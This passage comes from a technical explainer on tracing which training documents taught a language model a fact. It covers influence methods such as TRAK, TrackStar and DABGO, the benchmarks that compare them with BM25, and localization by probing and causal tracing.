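*TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) combines this with a simplification of the model, treating the network's output as if it changed linearly with the parameters. The network then behaves like logistic regression, a simple classifier, with gradients as its inputs. Statisticians have had a good approximation to the leave-one-out effect in logistic regression since 1981. It corrects for how much each example holds the parameters in place by itself. In the example with 2, 4 and 9, the 9 supplies a third of the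 curvature, so the correction divides the predicted move of −4/3 by 2/3 and gives the exact answer, −2.

TRAK leaves this correction out, because Park and colleagues found that it made no difference to the quality of the scores, as *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) recounts. What remains is

score(d, q) = φ(q)ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ φ(d) · (1 − p(d)),

where φ is a shortened gradient, Φ contains those of all the training examples, and p(d) is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer for d. The matrix ΦᵀΦ takes the place of the Hessian and is small enough to invert. For language models, the gradients are those of the log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), and not of the loss.

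To test TRAK, Park and colleagues trained models on random subsets of the data and checked whether the summed scores of the examples in each subset predicted the output of the model trained on it. On an image classifier and a small language model, TRAK did as well as a method that needs thousands of retrained models, with a hundredth to a thousandth of the computation. But it still averages over a few trained models, and pretraining even a second large language model is rarely affordable.

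If the projection is too short, it can also hide relevant examples among irrelevant ones. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) analyses this mathematically. If the projection shortens the gradients a hundredfold, the influence of a relevant example can shrink by a factor of about 100, while the theoretical limit on an irrelevant example's score shrinks by a factor of only about 10.

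### TrackStar

TrackStar is the method that Chang and colleagues used to find the passages about the Amsterdam orchestra and the California professor described earlier. It combines ideas from TracIn and TRAK, and it was the first such method to search the entire pretraining text of a model with 8 billion parameters. It converts each passage, and each query, into a short vector in five steps:

1. Calculate the gradient of the loss. For a query, only the tokens of the answer count.
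2. Divide each number in the gradient by its typical size during training. The training algorithm already keeps a running estimate of the square of this size, so the correction is nearly free. It stops a few parameters with very large gradients from dominating the score.
3. Shorten the result to 65,536 numbers by random projection.
4. Correct for curvature by multiplying by R^(−1/2), where R is a mixed Hessian.
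5. Divide the vector by its own length.

The score is the product of the passage's vector and the query's vector. The mixed Hessian is

R = λ R_eval + (1 − λ) R_train,

where R_train comes from the gradients of the passages and R_eval from those of the queries. (This λ is a mixing weight, and has nothing to do with damping.) A query such as "Carleton College is located in the following country: USA" shares its wording with thousands of others in the test, and without the mixture, the top results tended to be passages that resembled the template and had nothing to do with Carleton College. R_eval reduces the weight of whatever the queries have in common. For web text, Chang and colleagues set λ to 0.99. Since R depends on the set of queries, the same passage can get a different score for the same query when the other queries change.

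Long or unusual passages can have very large gradients, which give them high scores for almost any query. Dividing each gradient by its length corrects for this. Suppose one passage's gradient has length 10 and a cosine of 0.1 with the query vector, while another's has length 1 and a cosine of 0.8. If the query vector has length 1, the dot products are 1.0 and 0.8, so the first passage ranks higher. After division, the scores are 0.1 and 0.8, so the second ranks higher. However, the score no longer estimates how much the answer's probability would change. A passage with a tiny gradient had little effect on the model at that point, but it can still rank first if its gradient points in the query's direction.

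TrackStar ranks influential passages better than earlier gradient methods, although BM25 still finds more passages that state the fact. TrackStar's index for 365 million passages takes up 87 terabytes, while a suffix array for the same 160 billion tokens would need little more than one terabyte. Longer vectors would probably have improved the results for the 8-billion-parameter model, but Chang and colleagues ran out of memory.

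### Following the training path

TracIn measures a document's effect at the moment of a training step and then stops. A more complete method would follow the effect through every later step. If a document drops out of the update at step t, the change in the query's final loss is approximately

η_t ∇L(q, θ_T)ᵀ [Π (I − η_k H_k)] ∇L(d, θ_t),

where T is the last step, H_k is the Hessian at step k, and the product runs over all the steps after t. Each factor describes how much of the disturbance survives one more step. With one parameter, a curvature of 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, each step keeps 90% of it, so about 35% is left after ten steps.

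In this formula, if the curvature H stays constant and the document is missing from every step, the surviving effects add up to η(1 + (1 − ηH) + (1 − ηH)² + …), which equals 1/H, the inverse Hessian in the influence function. The influence function therefore corresponds to training forever near one minimum. Following the actual training path avoids that assumption, which answers part of the theoretical objection.

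The training path is difficult to follow because it may have hundreds of thousands of steps. SOURCE, which Bae and other researchers proposed in 2024, divides training into a few segments and treats the gradients and curvature as stable within each. MAGIC, which Andrew Ilyas and Logan Engstrom proposed in 2025, works backwards through a recorded run to calculate the derivative exactly. Sindlinger and colleagues say that both could match the leave-one-out effect more closely, but excluded them from their comparison because they scale poorly to many queries.

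How accurate are methods of this kind? Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, found that the largest correctable error came from assuming the wrong training algorithm. The formula above describes plain gradient descent, but most developers use AdamW, which keeps a running average of past gradients and adjusts the step size for each parameter. The team derived a version for AdamW and compared both with the true effect of leaving an example out of a single step. The table shows rank correlations for two language models:

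| Model and learning rate | Plain gradient descent formula | AdamW formula |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2, 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The AdamW formula was better in every case, but it did well only when the learning rate was low. The remaining error comes mostly from treating each step as a straight line. It grows with the size of the steps and with the number of steps between the document and the end of training. That is discouraging for pretraining, which uses long runs and relatively high learning rates. A document from the first week of OLMo's training would be about the worst case for such a method. (These experiments involved fine-tuning or continued pretraining, so nobody has measured how bad it would be.)

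### Reversing the direction

Swapping the query and the document doesn't change the result of the influence formula, because the Hessian is symmetric. A method can therefore train the model on the query and measure how its loss on each document changes, instead of estimating how each document affects its loss on the query.

Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, do this in both directions. Their method, DABGO, takes a sentence that the model generated and makes two copies of the model. One copy takes ten steps of gradient descent, which make the sentence more likely, and the other takes ten steps of gradient ascent, which make it less likely. Both use a rough curvature correction to limit the damage to everything else. Each training passage then gets the score

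|L(d, θ₋) − L(d, θ₊)|,

where θ₋ are the parameters after descent and θ₊ those after ascent. Passages whose loss differs most between the two copies rank highest.

Each document needs only two loss calculations and no gradient, so there is no index of gradients to store. But every new query requires running all the candidate passages through two new models. Taking the absolute value also discards the sign, so a passage that made the sentence less likely can rank as high as one that made it more likely.

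Berdoz and colleagues tested DABGO on small GPT-2-style models. They trained the original model for one step on each method's top-ranked passages and measured how much the probability of the generated sentence rose or fell. For the model trained on Wikipedia abstracts, the average change with the top ten passages was 78% for DABGO, 57% for BM25 and 9% for TrackStar. With only the top passage, the change was larger for BM25 (159%) than for DABGO (134%). Using both ascent and descent worked better than ascent alone, which earlier methods had relied on.

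TrackStar scored 9%, the same as randomly chosen passages. This is surprising because it did well in its own tests, though the version used here lacked the query-specific part of the mixed Hessian. Retraining provides better evidence for DABGO. Berdoz and colleagues removed the passages DABGO ranked highest and trained new models from scratch. The loss on the generated text rose more than when they removed the other methods' top passages. However, they did this for just four samples, all from a model trained on about 2 million tokens of literature.

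### Models trained in several stages

Most people use models that were trained further after pretraining. If a chatbot states the Space Needle fact, the source is probably a pretraining document, but later training has changed the parameters. Grosse and colleagues avoided this problem by studying pretrained models. They say their results show how a response became part of the model's initial repertoire, not why the finished assistant gives that response rather than another.

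Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models*, extend the formula to two stages. They assume that fine-tuning keeps the parameters close to the pretrained ones, as if the fine-tuning loss included a penalty of (α/2)‖θ − θ_pt‖², where θ_pt are the pretrained parameters. The influence of a pretraining document on the fine-tuned model is then

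∇L(q, θ_ft)ᵀ (H_ft + αI)⁻¹ H_pt⁻¹ ∇L(d, θ_pt),

where θ_ft are the fine-tuned parameters, and H_pt and H_ft are the Hessians of the two stages. Read from right to left, the formula first estimates how removing the document would have moved the pretrained parameters, then how much of that movement would have survived fine-tuning. With one parameter, the share that survives is α / (H_ft + α). If α is 1 and the fine-tuning data has a curvature of 3, that share is a quarter. (The formula leaves out the α on top, which is the same for every document.) Where the fine-tuning data constrains the parameters strongly, the pretraining document has little say in the final answer.

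Bao and colleagues use EK-FAC for both Hessians and choose the candidate documents with a search by meaning. On their own fact-tracing benchmark, the two-stage formula did better than the one-stage version. However, the penalty is assumed for convenience. Ordinary fine-tuning has no such term, so it doesn't supply a value for α.

It is also unclear how far the approach extends to a model with as many training stages as Olmo 3. By the same reasoning, each additional stage would add another inverse Hessian and another assumption that the parameters stayed close. Reinforcement learning fits even less well. The formula holds the later training data fixed, but in reinforcement learning the model learns from text it generates itself, and removing a pretraining document could change that text.

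## Do influence methods find the documents that taught the fact?

An influence method scores every training document for a query, so a researcher can rank the documents and inspect the top of the list. Since 2022, researchers have disagreed about how good these lists are, largely because they disagree about whether the top documents should be the ones that state the fact or the ones that changed the model's answer. A method that does well by one standard can do badly by the other.

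### How to score a ranking

Suppose that three documents in a collection state the Space Needle fact, and a method ranks them 2nd, 7th and 40th. Mean reciprocal rank, the measure used earlier for code search, considers only the highest of them:

MRR = (1/|Q|) Σ 1/rank(q),

where the sum runs over the set of queries Q, and rank(q) is the position of the first supporting document. This query contributes ½.

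Recall at k is the share of the supporting documents that appear in the top k. Here, recall at 10 is two-thirds. Some researchers use the same name for a looser measure, which counts a query as a success if at least one supporting document is in the top k. By that measure, this query scores 1. Precision at k is the share of the top k that are supporting documents, so precision at 10 is 0.2.

None of these measures involves the model, so they can't tell whether a document influenced it. Chang and colleagues, who developed TrackStar, therefore added the tail-patch test. They take the finished model, train it for one more step on a single document, and measure the change in the probability of the answer:

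tail-patch(d, q) = p(answer after the step on d) − p(answer before it).

If the probability of "1962" rises from 0.40 to 0.42, the document scores 2 percentage points. A method's score is the average over its top ten documents for each query.

### A win for BM25

Akyürek and colleagues built the first benchmark in 2022. They needed facts with a known source, so they fine-tuned mT5, a Google model that fills in blanks, on sentences from Wikipedia abstracts. For the main test, they kept the facts that mT5 got wrong before fine-tuning and right afterwards. The sentences stating those facts presumably taught them to the model.

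Calculating gradients for all 1.6 million training examples would have taken too much computation, so for each query the researchers ranked a short list containing all the supporting sentences, BM25's top 100 results, 100 random examples with the same answer and 100 other random examples. This made the task easier for the influence methods, because the list contained only a few hundred wrong sentences, but it didn't change BM25's score.

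BM25 still scored highest, with a mean reciprocal rank of 77.6 out of 100, compared with 62.4 for the best version of TracIn. Combining TracIn with a comparison of the model's internal representations raised the score to 67.7.

TracIn did better with checkpoints from mT5's original pretraining than with checkpoints from the fine-tuning meant to teach the facts. mT5 had already processed all of Wikipedia, so it may have partly learned many of the answers before fine-tuning. Akyürek and colleagues call this problem saturation. If the model has already learned a fact, another sentence about it produces only a small gradient, so TracIn gives that sentence a low score, which may be correct.

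They also built a second dataset about invented things, which mT5 could not have known. Each thing had four names, such as "entity-4" and "IV-entity", so a document and a query could refer to it by different names. On this dataset, TracIn scored 100 and BM25 87.7. Since the new dataset removed both the model's prior knowledge and much of the shared wording, the result can't show which had lowered TracIn's earlier score.

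### TrackStar on a whole training set

Influence methods score better when they search a short list of sentences than when they search a full dataset. TRAK had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.401 when Chang and colleagues gave it 300 wrong sentences per query, but only 0.001 when it had to search all 19.6 million sentences in the dataset. They attribute most of the drop to the type of gradient TRAK uses and to its failure to correct for the gradients' length.

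In their main test, they traced 5,415 facts through all 365 million passages of C4, the web text they had used to train their 8-billion-parameter model. They used a separate language model to check whether each passage supported the fact.

| Method | Mean reciprocal rank | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Tail-patch score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.641 | 88.9% | +0.83 |
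| Embedding search | 0.601 | 80.8% | +0.54 |
| Gradient similarity, corrected for length | 0.261 | 45.1% | +1.95 |
| TrackStar | 0.346 | 58.1% | +2.11 |

BM25 was much better at finding passages that state the fact, but training on TrackStar's passages raised the probability of the answer two and a half times as much as training on BM25's. In a smaller experiment on Wikipedia sentences, training on sentences labelled as stating the fact raised the probability by 0.52 points, while training on TrackStar's choices raised it by 0.90. Even a search that found only sentences stating the fact would therefore have scored lower than TrackStar on the tail-patch test.

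Chang and colleagues conclude that support and influence differ, and they examined TrackStar's results to see what the influential passages contained. For moderately common facts, whose two entities appeared together in 100 to 1,000 passages, close to 40% of the top ten passages stated the fact. About another 40% mentioned at least part of one of the entities' names. Overall, 62% of the passages contained at least part of the answer.

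Other passages supplied a step in an inference. For a query about the native language of Carel Steven Adama van Sheltema, the top passage gave his birthplace as Amsterdam, which makes Dutch a good guess. Some results were noise. When the model wrongly answered that the word "Présent" is English, one of the top results was a web page repeating the message that an entry was "only available in English". A passage's gradient adds up the contributions of all its tokens, so a page can rank highly by repeating something only slightly relevant.

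TrackStar found fewer supporting passages for the most common facts, those with at least 10,000 co-occurrences. Some of these facts were badly worded, and saturation may explain the lower number for others, such as Munich being in Germany.

The method has some use for investigating errors. The model got 1,592 of the facts wrong, and for 28.5% of them TrackStar found a passage that supported the model's answer. Many of these answers were correct alternatives. For example, the expected answer for Ricky Gervais's occupation was "comedian", but the model gave "actor". The passages for the other errors more often matched only part of a name, which suggests that the model was guessing.

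TrackStar got better at finding supporting passages as the models got larger and were trained for longer. Chang and colleagues take this as a sign that more capable models rely more on text that actually states a fact. This is reasonable, but the improvement could also come from better models having less noisy gradients.

### What one more training step can't show

The tail-patch test trains a fully trained model on one more document and measures how much the probability of the correct answer rises. If OLMo already gives "1962" a probability of 0.99, even the page that taught it the fact can raise that by at most one percentage point. A low score can therefore mean either that the document is irrelevant or that the model already learned the fact from it.

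Fact tracing is meant to find the documents that taught a model something it already knows. These can differ from the documents that would add the most in further training. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) similarly argues that the examples that influenced a model most need not be the best ones to train it on next.

The test also resembles what gradient methods calculate, which gives them an advantage over BM25. Even so, plain gradient similarity, with no correction for length, scored only 0.04 points on C4.

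Removing the documents and retraining would be a better test. Chang and colleagues couldn't afford that with an 8-billion-parameter model, but Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *DATE-LM*, did it on a much smaller scale. They fine-tuned three models on 6,708 examples from Akyürek and colleagues' benchmark, ten of which supported each fact. They then removed the ten examples that each method ranked highest and trained the models again. The table compares BM25 with LESS, a gradient method that corrects for the training algorithm:

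| Model | Recall at 50, BM25 | Recall at 50, LESS | Accuracy after removing BM25's choices | Accuracy after removing LESS's choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 0.780 | 0.174 | 49.3% | 36.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.858 | 0.165 | 35.7% | 30.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.866 | 0.036 | 39.3% | 29.3% |

LESS found very few of the supporting examples, yet removing the examples it chose did more damage in every model than removing those chosen by BM25. This is the best reason to believe that influence methods detect something real that BM25 misses. A control that removed random examples would make the evidence more convincing, because retraining alone can change some answers.

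### Taking away the shared words

Jiao and colleagues suspected that BM25 had high recall because the benchmark's queries and supporting sentences share rare names. For their own test, they took short factual prompts with one of 20 answers, such as Microsoft or Italy. In half of the training examples, they replaced the correct answer with a false one, such as Google for Microsoft or Canada for Italy. After fine-tuning, the models sometimes made the same substitution in prompts they had not trained on, and the task was to find the altered examples responsible.

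The ranking of the methods reversed between the old benchmark and the new one. The table shows recall at 50 on both. Representation similarity compares the model's internal activity on two texts and uses no gradients.

| Model and benchmark | BM25 | Representation similarity | Gradient similarity, corrected for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, old | 0.780 | 0.120 | 0.226 |
| Pythia 1B, new | 0.305 | 0.376 | 0.493 |
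| Llama 3.2 1B, old | 0.858 | 0.450 | 0.129 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, new | 0.236 | 0.552 | 0.584 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, old | 0.866 | 0.370 | 0.257 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, new | 0.313 | 0.625 | 0.626 |

In the largest model, representation similarity found as many of the altered examples as gradient similarity did, but removing its top choices was less effective at eliminating the false answers. Jiao and colleagues removed the top ten examples each method chose for each altered answer, then retrained the model. It still gave the false answer 20.2% of the time after they removed representation similarity's choices, compared with 1.0% for gradient similarity and 27.3% for BM25.

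However, the new benchmark changes more than the wording. One of its queries asks where Pietro Ferrero's life ended, and the model answers "Canada". One of the altered training examples gives Canada as the origin of caciocavallo, an Italian cheese. That example doesn't mention Ferrero, but it could have taught the model a habit of writing "Canada" where "Italy" belongs. BM25 has almost nothing to match except the word "Canada". The test shows that influence methods can trace this kind of habit, but it is weaker evidence of whether they can find the page that taught a model where Ferrero died.

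*DataDignity* tests ordinary facts and includes documents with misleading wording. Its benchmark, FakeWiki, contains 3,537 invented encyclopedia articles. Each article has paraphrases that keep the facts and "anti-documents" that keep the topic, the name and much of the wording but delete or change the facts needed to answer the questions. If the Space Needle were invented, its anti-document might describe the tower in detail but leave out the fair it was built for. A method that only matches documents by topic would rank this page highly.

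The researchers trained nine models further on FakeWiki, asked them questions about it, and used each method to search for the source. A query counted as a success if the top ten results included the article or one of its valid variants. For plainly worded questions, the best of eleven text-matching methods succeeded 55.7% of the time. A ranker trained to tell real sources from anti-documents reached 77.2%. When the questions were indirect or needed several steps, the figures fell to 12.0% and 17.7%.

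FakeWiki shows how much topic similarity can mislead a search, but it doesn't settle the dispute because its comparison includes neither BM25 nor any influence function. The trained ranker also learned from thousands of answers with known sources, which nobody has for a real pretraining collection. The researchers describe a high rank as evidence that a document supports the answer, not as proof that it caused the answer.

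### Why repeated facts are hard to trace

By 2026, BM25 had won on some benchmarks and lost on others, and the benchmarks differed in too many ways to tell why. In October, Yu and colleagues published CATT, the Controlled Attribution Benchmark, which changes one property at a time. One of its tasks uses the invented functions described earlier, each of which returns a constant. Claude wrote documents about each function in seven styles, including a tutorial and a cheat sheet, and the team fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on these documents.

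A query might be "The output of f7(12) is", a wording that no document about f7 uses. Some versions of the benchmark add distractors, one-line documents such as "The output of g7(58) is v7". A distractor has the same form as the query and ends in the right value but is about another function.

Yu and colleagues measured recall at N, where N is the number of documents stating each fact. TRAK's recall fell from about 0.9 with one document per fact to below 0.1 with 50. EK-FAC's fell from 0.70 to 0.45 over the same range, and every other gradient method stayed below 0.35. Adding distractors reduced TRAK's recall to almost zero. BM25 still did well, because a function's name is rare and appears in all the documents about it.

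An influence method may be right to give each of 50 redundant documents a low score, but it shouldn't rank documents about the wrong function above them. Yu and colleagues traced this error to two causes.

The first is the loss. Cross-entropy is the usual name for the training loss, −log p. An alternative is the negative log-odds, −log(p / (1 − p)). Their slopes with respect to p are

−1/p and −1/(p(1 − p)).

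At p = 0.99, these are about −1.01 and −101. Both slopes pass through the same network to reach the parameters, so the full gradients differ by the same factor:

∇L(cross-entropy) = (1 − p) · ∇L(log-odds).

A model that has learned a fact well confidently predicts the tokens that state it. When such a token has a predicted probability of 0.99, its cross-entropy gradient is only 1% of its log-odds gradient. For a harder-to-predict token with a probability of 0.2, the figure is 80%. An arbitrary number in an example can therefore count for far more than the value that answers the query.

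The second cause is averaging. A document's score combines the scores of all its tokens, but only a few tokens carry the fact. The rest add noise, an effect Yu and colleagues call dilution.

Their repair is to use log-odds gradients and average only the highest-scoring tokens in each document, ten in the example below. It shows the recall of plain gradient similarity with 50 documents per fact and distractors:

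| Loss | All tokens | Top ten tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| Log-odds | 0.35 | 1.00 |

Neither change is enough alone, but together they find every document. Averaged over all versions of the benchmark, the two changes raised recall by between 35 percentage points, for TrackStar, and 72, for gradient similarity. (The version of TrackStar here lacked the mixed Hessian and the correction for the training algorithm, so its scores may be lower than the full method's.)

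TRAK already used log-odds gradients, but it multiplied each score by 1 − p(d), which largely restored the behaviour of cross-entropy. The fix is to drop that factor.

Replacing cross-entropy with log-odds changes what the score means. The original score estimates the effect of giving the document less weight in training, while the log-odds version gives a document credit if its tokens depend on the same parameters as the answer, however well the model has learned those tokens. This seems closer to the question of which document taught the fact, but the original derivation no longer applies, so the evidence for the new score has to come from experiments.

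Some of that evidence comes from retraining on Akyürek and colleagues' benchmark. Yu and colleagues removed the documents that each method ranked highest and measured the drop in accuracy. When they removed the most documents, switching to log-odds increased the drop from 8% to 40% for TRAK. With both changes, it rose from 7% to 23% for gradient similarity and from 30% to 46% for EK-FAC. The better rankings therefore identified documents the model had needed. Choosing the top ten tokens made much less difference here, at most six points in either direction.

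It is too early to say how well the repair works for pretraining, because these experiments used fine-tuning and the CATT queries all have one-token answers. The best number of tokens to keep also depends on the task, and there is no obvious way to choose it without known sources.

### Sentences that mention only half the fact

Fine-tuning on invented facts leaves out most of what makes pretraining difficult. In a November 2026 study, Sindlinger and colleagues trained small GPT-2-style models from scratch on real text, one on 5.6 billion tokens of openly licensed documents and one on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia. For facts whose two entities co-occurred at least ten times, they removed every sentence that mentioned both. If an entity had fewer than 30,000 mentions, they also removed the sentences that mentioned it alone. They then trained new models on the remaining text.

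The drop in accuracy mentioned earlier was only 3 to 4 points because gains on some facts partly offset larger losses on others. The original Wikipedia model got about 660 of the 3,221 tested facts right, and the filtered model failed on 261 of those, or about 40%. But the filtered model also got more than 150 facts right that the original had got wrong. Sindlinger and colleagues suggest that removing one answer can help with another. With "Warsaw" gone from the text, for instance, "Prague" has less competition as the capital of the Czech Republic. Some of the changes are probably noise, since the researchers trained each model only once.

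The facts that the filtered models lost make a good test for influence methods, because the removed sentences are known to have mattered as a group. The researchers scored each sentence by its influence on the correct statement minus its influence on a false one, then checked how many of the top ten mentioned both entities in the fact. At most 35% did in the openly licensed text, and at most 26% did in Wikipedia. The same methods did better on some points of grammar. For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the top results contained the same construction.

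For Wikipedia and the K-FAC method, 66% of the top ten sentences mentioned only one of the fact's two entities, such as Paris without France, and 19% mentioned both. About a fifth were fragments like "Buenos Aires, October 23." The researchers attribute these to the correction for gradient length, which gives heavy weight to a lone name in a very short sentence. A few sentences stated the same relation for a different entity, such as the capital of another country.

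Some of the single mentions may not be failures. The filter had removed many such sentences too, so some may be part of the text the model needed. They could also teach the model which answers are common, as Chang and colleagues suggested for TrackStar. The test can't separate sentences that mattered in these indirect ways from those the method ranked highly by accident. Separating them would require removing only the single mentions and training again.

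BM25 did worse than the influence methods on facts in this test, but the scoring put it at a disadvantage. Subtracting the score for "Paris is in Germany" from the score for "Paris is in France" cancels out the words the two statements share, so only "France" and "Germany" affect BM25's ranking. When Sindlinger and colleagues ranked sentences by the correct statement alone, BM25 did much better.

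### When no document contains the answer

All of these tests use factual questions, for which a supporting document might exist. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) compared factual questions with simple mathematical problems. It used EK-FAC to rank documents from a sample of 2.5 billion pretraining tokens for two models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters.

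The most influential documents often contained the answer for the factual questions, but usually not for the mathematical problems. The documents that influenced the mathematical answers showed how to do a similar calculation or described the procedure in general terms. For example, a model asked for the slope of a line might draw on a page that works out the slope of a different line. Recall and mean reciprocal rank are of little use for such problems, because they measure how well a method finds documents that state the answer, and those usually aren't the influential ones.

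According to Sindlinger and colleagues' summary of the results for facts, a supporting document reached the top 500 in only 30% to 55% of cases. Someone who read only the first few results would usually not find the source.

For broader abilities, there may be no single document worth looking for. In *Capability Provenance in Language Models*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) used TrackStar to study where Olmo 3 gets its social reasoning, meaning its ability to interpret people's beliefs, feelings and intentions. Scores for single documents were too noisy, so the team added the scores up by category. Ai2, the institute that built the model, reports in *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) that the team sampled 5.68 million of about 1.26 billion documents, spread across 576 categories of topic and format.

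The analysis covered four benchmarks. On SocialIQA, which tests social reasoning, Olmo 3 relied unusually heavily on literature, writing about social life, customer support and question-and-answer threads. On the other three, two of factual knowledge and one of scientific reasoning, it drew more on technical documentation and science writing. The sources for social science questions were more like those for physics questions than those for social reasoning, which suggests that the type of task mattered more than the subject.

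Matlin and colleagues then made Olmo 3 "unlearn" the most influential documents in the literature category by training it further to undo their effect. Its SocialIQA score fell more than when they did the same with random documents from that category, which rules out the explanation that unlearning any literature would do equal harm. But unlearning, like tail-patching, alters a finished model, so it only shows what the model depends on now. The model might have acquired the same ability from other text if those documents had never been there.

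## What do a model's weights and activations reveal about a fact?

Matlin and colleagues needed Olmo 3's training documents to make it unlearn part of its social reasoning, but localization requires only the finished model. Researchers examine its weights, the parameters that stay fixed after training, or its activations, the numbers it computes with those parameters while processing a prompt.

### Probing

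A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input. To find out whether a layer carries the location of a landmark, a researcher could run prompts about hundreds of landmarks, save the layer's activations h at the end of each name, and train the probe to separate landmarks in Seattle from the rest. The usual choice is logistic regression,

P(Seattle) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b))),

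where training the probe sets the numbers in w and b and leaves the model unchanged. The researcher should keep the Space Needle out of the probe's training examples, because otherwise the probe could memorize the answer itself.

If the probe then places the Space Needle in Seattle, the information is available at that layer, but the model may not use it. In *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?*, Kadir, Hossain and colleagues (2026) ranked neurons, the single units of a network, by how well their activity indicated that the prompt asked for a domain name or IP address, and then by how much silencing them hurt the answer. The same neuron came first in both rankings in only one of five models. The models had to copy the answer from the prompt, so this is indirect evidence about stored facts.

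Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested whether probes can find the place that controls a behaviour. They trained a probe on each of the 1,024 attention heads (units that work in parallel in an attention layer) of a 7-billion-parameter model to separate true answers from false ones. Adding a fixed vector at the 16 heads with the most accurate probes made the model's answers more truthful, while doing the same at 16 random heads often had no noticeable effect. This difference looked like good evidence that the probes had found the right place.

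Wang and Veitch then trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads, and editing the random heads worked as well as editing the chosen ones. They also edited 24 heads one at a time, and five of these edits worked as well as fine-tuning the whole model. None of those five heads had an accurate probe.

### Causal tracing

Causal tracing changes the activations and measures the effect on the answer. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* introduced it for facts in 2022. It runs the same prompt three times, for example "The Space Needle is in downtown":

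1. The clean run processes the prompt normally and saves all the activations.
2. The corrupted run adds random noise to the representation of "Space Needle" before the first layer.
3. The restored run adds the same noise, but puts back the clean activation at one token and one layer.

Suppose that "Seattle" has a probability of 0.90 in the clean run and 0.05 in the corrupted run. Putting back the activation at the end of "Needle" in layer 15 raises it to 0.45. The total effect of the noise is

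TE = P(clean) − P(corrupted) = 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85,

and the indirect effect of the restored activation is

IE = P(restored) − P(corrupted) = 0.45 − 0.05 = 0.40.

Restoring this activation therefore recovers 0.40 / 0.85, or 47%, of the lost probability. If restoring the activation at "downtown" raised the probability to only 0.06, its indirect effect would be 0.01. The effects of different layers don't add up to the total, because each layer passes on much of what it receives from the one before.

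The original experiments traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring layer 15 at the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring the contributions of feed-forward layers recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. The researchers concluded that feed-forward layers in the middle of the network recall facts about a subject when the model processes the last token of the subject's name.

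Later work partly confirmed this. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, traced facts in 17 models and found the same pattern in the GPT and LLaMA families. In Qwen models, and in a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, attention in the earliest layers had the larger effect. One of their tests conflicted with this, because leaving the early attention layers in their corrupted state barely reduced the recovery. They concluded the test hadn't suppressed attention enough. When they blocked attention's output completely, the results supported their finding.

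The layer to which a fact is traced can also depend on the wording of the prompt. *KnowledgeDebugger* (Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, 2026) traced the Space Needle's location to layer 18 of GPT-2 XL with the prompt "The Space Needle is located in downtown", but to layer 14 with "You can find the Space Needle in downtown". Three prompts about the Eiffel Tower gave layers 12, 16 and 20. These few examples were hand-picked, but they are enough to show that one prompt can't reliably identify a fact's layer.

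### Causal tracing in diffusion language models

A diffusion language model starts with an answer made entirely of blanks and fills them in over several steps, using the text on both sides of each blank. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) tested whether such models recall facts in the same place as models that predict the next token. They added eight blanks to the end of each prompt and measured the probability of the right answer at the first blank.

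The peak was again in the early-to-middle feed-forward layers at the end of the subject's name, but it was weaker. Tracing effects tend to be larger for facts a model is confident about, so Park and Jo compared models at similar levels of confidence. The table shows the highest share of the lost probability recovered by restoring activations. LLaDA and Dream are diffusion models, and each appears beside an ordinary model of similar size.

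| Probability of the right answer before noise | LLaMA | LLaDA | Qwen | Dream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1–0.2 | 71% | 21% | 84% | 34% |
| 0.5–0.6 | 76% | 19% | 66% | 41% |
| 0.9–1.0 | 86% | 49% | 93% | 67% |

Park and Jo take the lower figures to mean that diffusion models spread recall over more layers and positions. LLaDA is better evidence than Dream that the location doesn't depend on learning to predict the next token, because LLaDA's developers trained it from scratch. Dream started from Qwen's parameters and could have inherited the location from Qwen.

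Park and Jo's results for Qwen differ from those of Choe and colleagues. Park and Jo found that feed-forward layers had the largest effect in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, followed by early attention. The Qwen model in Choe and colleagues' main results had 1.5 billion parameters, so size may explain the difference.

### How the model gets from the subject to the answer

Causal tracing finds activations that carry a fact, but leaves open how the fact reaches the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. In 2023, Geva, Bastings and colleagues, in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, proposed three steps. For a prompt such as "Beats Music is owned by", they are:

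1. Early feed-forward layers enrich the representation at the end of "Beats Music" with many things associated with the company.
2. Attention carries information about the relation, "is owned by", to the last token of the prompt.
3. In later layers, attention uses the relation to extract the matching attribute, "Apple", from the enriched subject.

They tested this account on GPT-2 XL and GPT-J by preventing the last token from attending to chosen words in a few neighbouring layers. Blocking the subject in the middle-to-upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other words lowered it by 35% to 45%, with the largest drop in earlier layers. Information about the relation therefore reaches the last token before information about the subject.

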